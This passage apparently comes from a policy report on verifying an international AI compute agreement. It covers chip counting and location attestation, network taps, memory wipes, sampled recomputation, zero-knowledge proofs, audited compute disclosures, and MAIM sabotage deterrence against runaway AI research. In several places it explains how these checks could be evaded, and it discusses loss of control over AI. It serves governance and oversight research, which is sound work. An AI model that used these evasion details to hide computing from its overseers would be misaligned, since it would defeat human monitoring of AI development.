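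Governments could track chips much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material. Owners declare their chips and inspectors check them, while other inspectors record new chips as they leave the factory. Inspectors later return to recount the chips, and use cameras to check that nobody has removed any. Missing chips are evidence of a hidden project, even if nobody knows where it is. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin physical inspections immediately because the inspections need no new technology, though they do require access.

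The main weakness of counting chips at the factory is that the count has to be very accurate, since an error of 1% in the world total would hide about two sites the size of Horinger. The method also misses chips that companies have already sold, many of which Koopmanschap and Barten could not trace to an owner. Outsiders can only estimate Huawei's output until Beijing admits inspectors to Chinese factories.

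Counting chips does not show who rents them. The US Commerce Department's November rule on rented compute should help, because it makes data centres abroad ask who their customers are. According to ChinaTalk, the department will treat a site that does not answer as a possible violator. The rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports their shipments every month, so the government will still have a record of where those chips went.

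Analysts can check a chip count by working back from use, as one of the two behind ChinaTalk's estimate for China did. By that analyst's reckoning, China's AI services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Chips that serve customers are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 of them. Another 128,000 for training brings the total to about 559,000. ChinaTalk assumed that only a fifth of all the chips in the country are working at any moment, because many are idle, in transit or waiting for installation:

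559,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

This result nearly matched the supply-side count, but the one-fifth figure is a rough guess. ChinaTalk gives a range of 10% to 30%, which would put the total anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The method would also miss a hidden project, which has no customers.

Finished models can also contain evidence of the chips used to train them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that Chinese companies trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Those companies can get such chips only by renting or smuggling them. This check works only on models that outsiders can examine.

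### Location reports from chips

Chips could also confirm their own location. A server in a known place would send the chip a message and time the reply, which the chip would sign with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays could explain it. Replies to several servers would narrow down the area without revealing the exact address, which may make the method easier for governments to accept.

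Anyone who extracted the secret key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart think chips will probably need better protection against tampering. Older chips would need a second processor beside them. A chip that stops replying may be in the wrong country, or it may have broken down or lost its connection, so inspectors would have to go and look.

People in Washington disagree about whether companies could do this soon. The Chip Security Act, a bill to stop American AI chips from reaching China illegally, would allow several ways of checking their location, including inspections, statements by companies and signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite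 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that Nvidia's staff told Representative Bill Foster they could do it. Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence package. Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law, but it may be weaker than it sounds. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the March version lets the Commerce Department choose among the methods, so it might never require signals from chips. Inspections would be "periodic", which does not mean random or at short notice, so an owner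 could move chips before the inspectors came. The department would also have up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman admits to having no legal training, but the objection to predictable inspections is sound.

The bill covers exported American chips. It would not show where Huawei's chips are or what an American company does with its chips at home. An agreement between the United States and China would need both kinds of information.

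### Many small sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, May 2026) found in a simulation that training spread over many small sites could exceed proposed limits. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft agreement contains one of those limits. Satellite images and power records are little help in finding small sites, and finding one would not prove that it was part of a larger training run.

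Rahman recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower protection, and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. Chip tracking is probably the most important, because it can reveal that a chip is missing wherever its owner has hidden it. The number of missing chips also gives inspectors an upper bound on the total compute at hidden sites.

Forensic accounting searches financial records for signs of undeclared data centres. Chips, rent, electricity and internet connections leave invoices, and buying similar equipment for many addresses is unusual. Tax authorities and banks already look for such patterns. The method should work best against a company that defies its own government. It is much weaker against a state, which can pay from a secret budget and tell its banks not to ask questions.

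The proposed memory rule would add to the register some clusters that a limit on computing power alone would miss. Memory is a sensible thing to measure because it limits the size of the model a cluster can handle. But universities, film studios and hospitals also own machines with a lot of memory, so more of them would have to register, and inspectors would have more innocent owners to check.

### Insiders and intelligence agencies

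People who work on a project can reveal its purpose, which may not be clear from photographs. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and say they have strong precedents. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs of the country's secret weapons work. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison, which gives others in his position a reason to keep quiet.

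Even so, a large project can be exposed even if only a tiny fraction of its staff are willing to talk. If 500 people know about it and each has a 1 in 4,300 chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 11%, the discovery rate assumed in the earlier table. This calculation assumes that they decide independently, which probably overstates the chance of discovery, since a state would choose its staff carefully and watch them. As AI takes over more of the research, projects are also likely to need fewer staff, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

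The Institute for Progress wants Congress to pass laws on how companies manage the risks of AI that does AI research, including protection for whistleblowers. Such laws would help against an American company that broke the rules, but an employee of a secret government project abroad would need another country to offer them safety.

The same report advises American intelligence agencies to "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", meaning ways to track other countries' compute without their consent. It also recommends that the agencies collect and analyse more information about foreign AI, and that the Commerce Department track where American chips are sold. This is sensible advice whether or not governments ever sign an agreement. There will be no inspectors without one, and if there is one, inspectors can use independent information to decide where to look and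 to check whether a country's declarations are honest.

Intelligence agencies can combine satellite images with intercepted messages, stolen documents and reports from informants, which outside analysts cannot do. But they can be wrong, as in 2002, when American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Agencies are also often reluctant to publish their evidence, because it could reveal how they got it. A government may therefore be confident that it has found a hidden site but fail to convince others.

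## Checking what declared data centres are used for

Inspectors can find a data centre and count its chips without knowing what the chips are used for. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a company could keep serving customers with its existing models but could not train a new one with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The same chips can do both. Training on 100,000 H100s at half their peak 16-bit speed would pass that limit in less than six hours.

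The company that runs a data centre knows what its chips are doing, but a rival government has little reason to trust its records. The company will not show a rival the weights, code and customers' messages that would serve as proof. Researchers call the party that runs the data centre the prover and the party that wants assurance the verifier. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would be both, so each would want checks that are strict on the other's data centres but don't expose secrets from its own.

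### Two tasks and six layers

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The first is to confirm declared uses. The verifier checks that the prover's models and outputs came from the code and data it declared, and that these meet the rules, for example that a model passed a required safety test. The second is to rule out undeclared uses, at both known and hidden data centres. Confirming declared uses achieves little alone, because a prover could declare a permitted job and run a forbidden one alongside it.

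The scheme covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so it would not catch small ones. It has six layers:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of what it runs | The verifier may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment beside the chips |
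| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate the chips' total activity, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Nobody can yet predict accurately how much power a job should use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in private | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie successfully |
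| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think that each of the six layers, fully built, could verify compliance without the others. If each had an even chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, a state that broke the rules would escape all six once in 64 attempts. Real layers are less independent than that, since a government that chose its staff for loyalty would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. The technical layers also need much more research before they could withstand a determined state, so for now the scheme relies mostly on people.

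Power metering can miss a lot of computing if it is the only layer of verification. Even if inspectors could predict a site's power use to within 1%, an error of that size at Colossus 2 would hide about 15,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform more than 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half.

### Evidence from inside the chip

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that can sign a statement of which code it is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this as a near-term option for checking how companies run their models. Cloud providers already offer the underlying technology, but Google and Amazon have not built it into their main AI services, and Anthropic and OpenAI document no such feature. A regulator could probably require it within two or three years. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending these signed statements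 to a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could watch.

This would suit a government checking its own companies. Between rivals, the signature can be trusted only if the chip can, and China would have to believe that no American agency had compromised Nvidia's designs or keys. Cankaya, in the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, thinks researchers should largely give up on building advanced chips that two hostile states both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without altering the visible circuit. Nuclear arms-control experts spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple devices.

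*Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful. It proposes installing narrow-purpose checking hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides inspect thoroughly, where they could run confidential checks. The disagreement affects how soon an agreement could start, because new chips take years to design and make, while Cankaya wants equipment that inspectors could add to existing data centres within weeks or months.

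### Limiting traffic between racks

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the two countries open their data centres to each other, and they need checks like these to enforce the plan's rules. The verification plan relies on four methods that don't require either side to trust the other's AI chips: limits on traffic, memory wipes, recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs.

The simplest method is to limit traffic between racks, the cabinets that hold up to several dozen chips each. When developers train a large model across many racks, the racks constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. Answering customers requires much less traffic, because each rack mostly receives and sends text. Inspectors could therefore have the fast network between racks removed and cap the speed of the ordinary one.

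Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes a second for each rack. At four bytes per token, that allows 2.5 million tokens a second, which is plenty for most chatbots. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so sending a set of corrections of that size would take:

(1.56 × 10¹²) ÷ 10⁷ = 156,000 seconds, or about 43 hours

In ordinary training, the racks make such an exchange at every step, and a step may take only seconds. The cap would make that kind of training thousands of times slower.

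A traffic limit reveals almost nothing about the prover's work. It is also cheap, though companies would have to rewrite some of their software. Services that handle video or spread one model over several racks would need a higher limit, and inspectors would have to return to check that nobody had added cables.

The main doubt is about training methods that need less communication, in which each rack trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally shares compressed updates. These methods would greatly shrink the penalty, but nobody has publicly shown how well they work across thousands of racks on a frontier model. They also make it possible to train across many small sites.

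A second doubt is whether rules can keep relying on the distinction between training a model and running it (inference). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this distinction may become unreliable as models gain more ability from running longer. Reasoning models also learn partly from their own attempts at problems, which they produce through inference, so a data centre that only ran inference could still supply a hidden training site with data.

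### Wiping memory

If a rack trained its own copy of a model for weeks, it would need to keep the results somewhere. Inspectors could stop it from accumulating them by making the prover erase the rack's memory at regular intervals and prove that it had done so. Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, a report of 2026 experiments by a hardware engineering firm, explains how the proof works:

1. The verifier sends the machine a random starting number.
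2. The machine calculates a long series of numbers from it, each depending on earlier ones, and writes them over all its memory.
3. The verifier asks for the numbers stored at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply.

If a machine had stored secret data in place of some of the numbers, it would have to recalculate them when asked. In Amodo's design for the main processor's memory, that takes at least 65,536 calculations, but the processor can do only about 40,900 in a millisecond. The verifier sees only random numbers, so it learns nothing about the prover's models.

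Generating the numbers is slow because only those that are hard to recalculate count towards the proof. Filling 130 gibibytes takes about 4.4 billion of these, and the machine has to calculate 9.1 trillion numbers to get them. At the processor's speed, that would take 61 hours. Splitting the memory into small sections and filling them in parallel cut the time sharply. From tests on Nvidia H200s, Amodo estimates 43 minutes for one tray of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, not counting its disks.

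Disks are much slower. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 and took 1 hour 35 minutes to fill. From this one drive, the firm estimated that a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take more than 24 hours, but nobody has yet wiped a whole rack this way. Writing to several disks at once might shorten the wipe, as might moving the disks out of the racks so that only faster memory needs wiping.

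The computing time lost depends heavily on which estimate of the wipe time is right. A 43-minute wipe every day would take the chips out of service for 3% of the time, while a 24-hour wipe every week would take them out for 14%, which few companies would accept. The prover would also have to wipe all connected devices at once, since data could otherwise move from one to another. A small part of the memory has to hold the software that does the wiping.

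Wipes are most useful alongside traffic limits. A rack limited to 10 megabytes a second could send out at most 864 gigabytes between daily wipes, a little over half of Kimi K3's weights, so it could not save a complete updated model in time. Compressed updates would still fit, so the combination would slow training but not prevent it.

### Recording traffic and recomputing a sample

Traffic limits and wipes make forbidden work difficult, but they don't show what the chips did. To find that out, the verifier needs evidence about individual jobs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting this evidence from the cables that connect a group of chips to the outside. The method uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Anyone with the data can recalculate its hash, but nobody can work backwards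 from the hash to the data.

The working paper builds a complete system around this idea:

1. Taps on the cables copy all traffic and calculate hashes of it.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover keeps the data. The prover also recalculates the hashes, to make sure that the taps are sending nothing else.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre.
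4. Computers belonging to the prover, the verifier and a third party separately repeat the declared computation and compare the results with the recorded traffic.
5. If the computers agree, a short verdict goes to both sides.

The prover cannot rewrite its records afterwards, because changed data would no longer match the hashes. The verifier can also recheck old records later with better software, so a prover that cheats would have to anticipate tests that do not exist yet.

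Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the taps would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre if they covered only its connections to the outside world. Traffic between the chips inside is far heavier, so recording it would be harder and might have to rely on random samples. Checking the answers sent to customers requires tapping only the outside connections, but checking training requires either tapping the connections between chips or treating a whole training cluster as one unit.

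Repeating a computation exactly is hard because chips round their results. The rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, and that order can change with the number of requests they process together. Cankaya argues that the prover only has to record a few details, such as the chip type, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch, and has demonstrated this with a 4-billion-weight model. A large training run involves much more software, some of it written by outside suppliers, and any update could stop the results from matching.

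The tapped cables also have to be the only way for data to get in or out. A prover might try to move data by another route, and Cankaya thinks inspectors can keep such leaks below a few thousand bits a second but can't eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, copying Kimi K3's weights would take almost 400 years, but sending a ten-page description of a new training method would take a few minutes. Cankaya wants much stricter protection for the sealed computers, because the verifier's own equipment there would handle the prover's secrets.

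### How many checks are enough

Recomputing everything would need a second data centre as large as the first, but a small random sample is enough to expose persistent cheating. If a fraction *p* of work units is illicit and the verifier checks *n* units at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A work unit here might be one customer's request. If 0.1% of units are illicit and the verifier checks 3,000:

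1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

| Units checked | Chance of catching a cheat if 1% are illicit | Chance if 0.1% are illicit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The total number of units doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks work as well for a billion requests as for a million. Sampling a large site therefore takes very little work for its size.

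Diverting even a tenth of a percent of a data centre's computing can be harmful. In a data centre with 200,000 H100s it amounts to 200 chips, which would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in about four months. A verifier that made 3,000 checks once would have a 5% chance of missing this, but repeating those checks every day would almost certainly catch it within two days. If a cheat used only two chips' worth of computing, the daily checks would have a 95% chance of finding it within 100 days. By then the two chips would have done less than 10²² FLOP, which the draft allows without a report.

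The calculation assumes that each unit involves a similar amount of computing, since otherwise a prover could put a lot of forbidden work into a few large units. It also assumes that checking an illicit unit always exposes it. If checks exposed only half of the illicit units examined, the verifier would need twice as many checks.

False alarms are a problem too. If faults and rounding errors made one compliant unit in 1,000 fail, 3,000 daily checks would produce about three failures, and a cheater could pass off a real violation as another malfunction. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system beforehand to learn which errors are normal, and to agree on a procedure for moving from a failed check to fuller disclosure and then deciding whether the cause was error or cheating.

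### Zero-knowledge proofs

Recomputation still requires the verifier's computers to handle the prover's secrets, even in a sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by giving cryptographic evidence that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For instance, a company could prove that an approved model produced a particular answer to a particular request without showing the model's weights. The verifier would still need the taps to know which traffic to ask about.

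Such proofs take much more computing than the work they check. One system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call these methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and prefer new hardware.

Cankaya answers that the verifier needs very few proofs. Each proof takes 803 seconds, so one chip can make about 108 a day. In a data centre with 200,000 chips handling 17 billion requests a day, 100 chips (0.05% of the total) could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of that day's requests were illicit.

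The estimate is less certain for frontier models. Cankaya assumes that a model 100 times larger needs only 10 times more computation for each proof, as zkLLM's results on much smaller models suggest. The same assurance would then take 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the site's chips. If the computation grew in proportion to the model's size, it would take 10,000 chips, or 5%. The estimate also counts one proof for the whole text of a request, but a model writes its answer one token at a time, and proving each token separately could take thousands of times more computation.

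Chips' rounding also complicates zero-knowledge proofs, which work with whole numbers and have to imitate the chips' arithmetic. Most systems hide the weights but require the prover to publish the model's design, which a company may consider a secret. Proofs that cover a frontier training run exist only as proposals. Cankaya therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup that could replace the sealed computers once the proofs improve.

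### What is ready now

Few of these methods have faced a serious attempt to defeat them. The start-up Lucid Computing runs tests on racks of H100 servers in which a government-funded team tries to cheat. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says the aim is to find out which combinations of checks survive attack, and at what cost. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development.

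*Verification for International AI Governance* concluded in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. The pilots have begun that work, but only on the scale of one rack, which is far smaller than a national network of data centres.

David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs* that an agreement to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down. Inspectors and satellites could check a shutdown fairly easily, since an idle site draws little power and gives off little heat, but it would also cut off the people and businesses that use those data centres. David, who is not a specialist, thinks new tools for verifying AI workloads would allow data centres to reopen. This is a good reason to develop the tools before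 an agreement, because governments are more likely to accept a less disruptive pause.

### Disclosures that auditors check

A government can start with its own companies, which it can compel to cooperate. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to improving models, to safety research and to serving customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company reported, and that the company isn't using other chips. Baker and colleagues set out the same two tasks.

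Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, argues that almost any rule to slow AI depends on such checks, even a rule that doesn't mention compute. If companies had to wait before using a new model internally, for example, auditors would need to know that no hidden chips were running it. Lifland also wants to limit research as well as large training runs, so that better methods do not pile up unused during a delay.

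*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), by two of Lifland's colleagues, describes the procedure in more detail. A company would log every job with its chip-hours and, depending on the kind of job, its user, model and data. AI tools and staff would then sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with an estimate of the errors and with descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as harmless. An outside auditor would check the whole report.

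In one example, a company that is not slowing down spends 66% of its compute on making models more capable. Under a slowdown, that share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

Sorting safety research from capability research would cause the most arguments, because a lot of safety research also makes models more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any work with such a benefit as capability research, but concede that it is hard to define precisely. They also want companies to publish in documents that carry penalties for false statements, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and moving later to financial disclosures. Executives who might shade the truth in a blog post would be more careful in a document that could put them in court. A foreign government has no such legal power over them, so a disclosure that satisfies Washington might not satisfy Beijing.

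Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but think that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. For OpenAI, which has an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents, an error that large would let about 100,000 escape the auditors. Running at half peak speed for 100 days, those chips could complete a training run about 85% as large as Grok 4's. That might be tolerable in a rule meant to slow the leading companies, but it would make a ban like MIRI's unenforceable.

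## Stopping a project once it is found

Inspectors and intelligence agencies can find a forbidden project, but governments have to stop it, and their options depend on how much they know. They can make a private demand on suspicion alone, but for a military strike they need to know where every important building is and have a good idea of what is inside.

| Response | What a government must know first | What can go wrong |
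|---|---|---|
| Private demand for an explanation or a visit | That something looks wrong, and roughly where | The project gets a warning |
| Sanctions | Who is behind the project, with evidence other governments will accept | They work slowly, and the evidence may expose its source |
| Cutting off chips | Who sells or rents them to the project | The project keeps the chips it owns |
| Covert sabotage | How the project's systems work, or who on its staff might help | The developers repair the damage |
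| Open cyberattack | Which site to disrupt, and who else relies on it | The other side hits back |
| Military strike | Every important site and its purpose | War |

Cutting off a project's chips works fastest when it rents them. Bombing China would not affect the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, but the countries hosting it could order the leases ended. None of these responses reliably destroys a model that already exists, because its developers may have copied the weights elsewhere.

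### The case for MAIM

In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known plan for stopping a rival's project. They think any state that tries to dominate others through AI can already expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, because the state might succeed or might lose control of what it builds. The threat of sabotage is supposed to deter states for some years, until they can move to an arrangement they can verify.

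To maintain this kind of deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on a ladder of responses that escalates from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They also want states to build data centres far from cities and to promise not to fortify them. They model this on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

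The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals can see a dangerous project.
2. They can disable it.
3. They will act in time.
4. The state running the project will believe the threat.

### Whether rivals can see the project

Hendrycks and colleagues think most AI companies are easy to spy on. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do research on better AI without human involvement.

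MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, objects that this red line comes very late and that a project can approach it in small steps. Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and foreign governments know less than developers. Inspections would help, but MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain them, and a state cannot credibly threaten sabotage over a line it cannot monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

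Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without an exact red line. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. States could start with a vague warning and make it more specific through talks.

MIRI has the stronger argument here, because the comparison is weaker than it looks. A government knows when its power grid has gone down, but a recursion would happen inside a company's computers. AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, and outsiders would struggle to tell when human researchers stopped mattering to it.

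### Whether they can disable it

Large data centres are vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and that burying one would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in all. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a third site in Bahrain. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. The attack shows that data centres are easy to hit, but it happened during a war and against commercial sites, so it doesn't show that hitting a few would end an AI project.

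MIRI thinks sabotage would only delay a rogue project. Developers who notice a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them.

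The AI Futures Project's estimate that a tenfold cut in compute slows an intelligence explosion about sixfold gives a rough idea of the damage needed. If an attack destroys a share *f* of the project's chips, the remaining work takes longer by a factor of about:

(1 / (1 − *f*))^0.78

| Share of chips destroyed | Time the remaining work takes |
|---|---|
| 11% | 1.1 times as long |
| 59% | Twice as long |
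| 90% | 6 times as long |

An attack on the scale of Stuxnet would therefore have little effect, and an attacker would have to destroy well over half of the chips to halve the project's speed. The delay would also shrink as the project rebuilt, unless the attacker could keep new chips from arriving. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. They add that MAIM would be worth having even if it failed to stop a determined state, because that state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project. This claim is more modest and more believable than the claim that rivals can disable a project.

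### Whether they will act in time

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments see training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. To act, leaders would have to be very confident that superintelligence was close and would let a rival dominate them.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI companies or to prepare cyberattacks against them. They also expect norms to change, as happened with nuclear weapons, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are probably right about the agencies. But political leaders decide whether to use what the agencies prepare, and Trump was still comparing fears about AI to hoaxes in September 2026.

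The time available is also disputed. MIRI notes that some people expect a recursion to run too fast for anyone to identify and respond to it, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. Escalating in many steps is only useful against a slow project. Suppose a rival needs two months to notice a recursion, one to convince its leaders, and one more to find out whether covert sabotage has worked. If the recursion takes a year, the rival has eight months left for stronger measures. If it takes six months, the rival has two, and if it takes three, the recursion ends before the sabotage has had any effect.

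### Whether the threat is believable

A threat deters a state only if ignoring it leaves the state worse off. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, objected that giving up a project costs about as much as having it sabotaged, since the state ends up without it either way. Suppose success is worth *V*, a failed attempt costs *C*, and sabotage works with probability *s*. Racing is then worth (1 − *s*)*V* − *sC* on average, and holding back is worth nothing, so the threat works only if:

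*s* > *V* / (*V* + *C*)

If success is worth ten times the cost of failure, sabotage has to work more than 91% of the time to deter a project. If it works half the time, failure has to cost at least as much as success is worth. MIRI therefore expects MAIM to end up relying on punishment, meaning attacks on things other than the project, which are much more likely to lead to war. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would value success less and be easier to deter.

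*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formal comparison with nuclear weapons. In its model, a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than:

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *I* is the attacker's losses from the attack itself, *D* is its losses from retaliation, and *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a state with a 10% chance of disarming its enemy gains from attacking only if the prize is worth more than 910. With a 90% chance, the threshold falls to about 12. States that can retaliate can therefore safely wait. The model assumes that whoever first builds AGI and controls it will dominate everyone else, leaving rivals unable to retaliate, and that rivals also suffer if the first builder loses control. Under those assumptions, waiting is dangerous for both sides.

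Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is about acting first, and say critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. They also argue that the victim doesn't need to know who sabotaged its project, because the risk of sabotage deters either way. This is hard to reconcile with their escalation ladder, whose early steps are supposed to warn a rival that worse will follow. If the developers mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary software fault, it may slow them down but won't warn them.

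The state under attack may also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American dominance than provoke one. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very hard to hack, MAIM would depend solely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

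Some analysts would rather reduce the need for threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry harder to disrupt, drawing on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Resilience is the better choice if being first to AGI brings only a limited advantage. But if a project might lose control of a superintelligence, tougher data centres would also make the project harder to stop.

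### Stokes's options for a state that has fallen behind

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers a case in which the US government finds that China is ahead in developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama White House, assumes in the paper that AGI is imminent or already here, without judging whether that is likely. He covers four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to get it, one has it alone, and both have it.

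A country that is behind could steal or reverse-engineer the leader's technology, sabotage its systems, or bomb them. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while missiles and bombs would "carry the most escalation risk". The headline overstates his support for bombing. CNAS recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, talks with China about AI, better tracking of the inputs to AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes concedes that American intelligence agencies have not for decades been organised to steal technology.

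At an event in September 2026, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. They would also have to choose which facilities to strike and which weapons to use, and weigh the risk of a general war.

- **How close the project is.** Stokes warns that AGI may arrive gradually and without anyone outside being able to observe it.
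- **Which sites matter.** Satellite images can show a data centre's size but not its users. If a project ran at five sites and analysts were 80% sure of each, the chance that they were right about all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, assuming independent errors.
- **Where else the work could continue.** Surviving staff with a copy of the weights and rented chips could resume it.

Two of Stokes's own findings weaken the case for striking first. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might take time or fail. He also finds that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley, though Beijing is giving it increasing priority. An American strike might therefore start a war over an advantage that China was not close to gaining.

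William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called striking Chinese data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". In China, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* described talk of attacking civilian infrastructure as indistinguishable from terrorism, and warned that such ideas could pass from think tanks into American policy. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party and often takes an indignant tone, so the article is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do. Still, MAIM depends on rivals seeing sabotage as a legitimate response to a dangerous project, and the article shows no sign of that view.

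### Violators and non-parties under MIRI's draft

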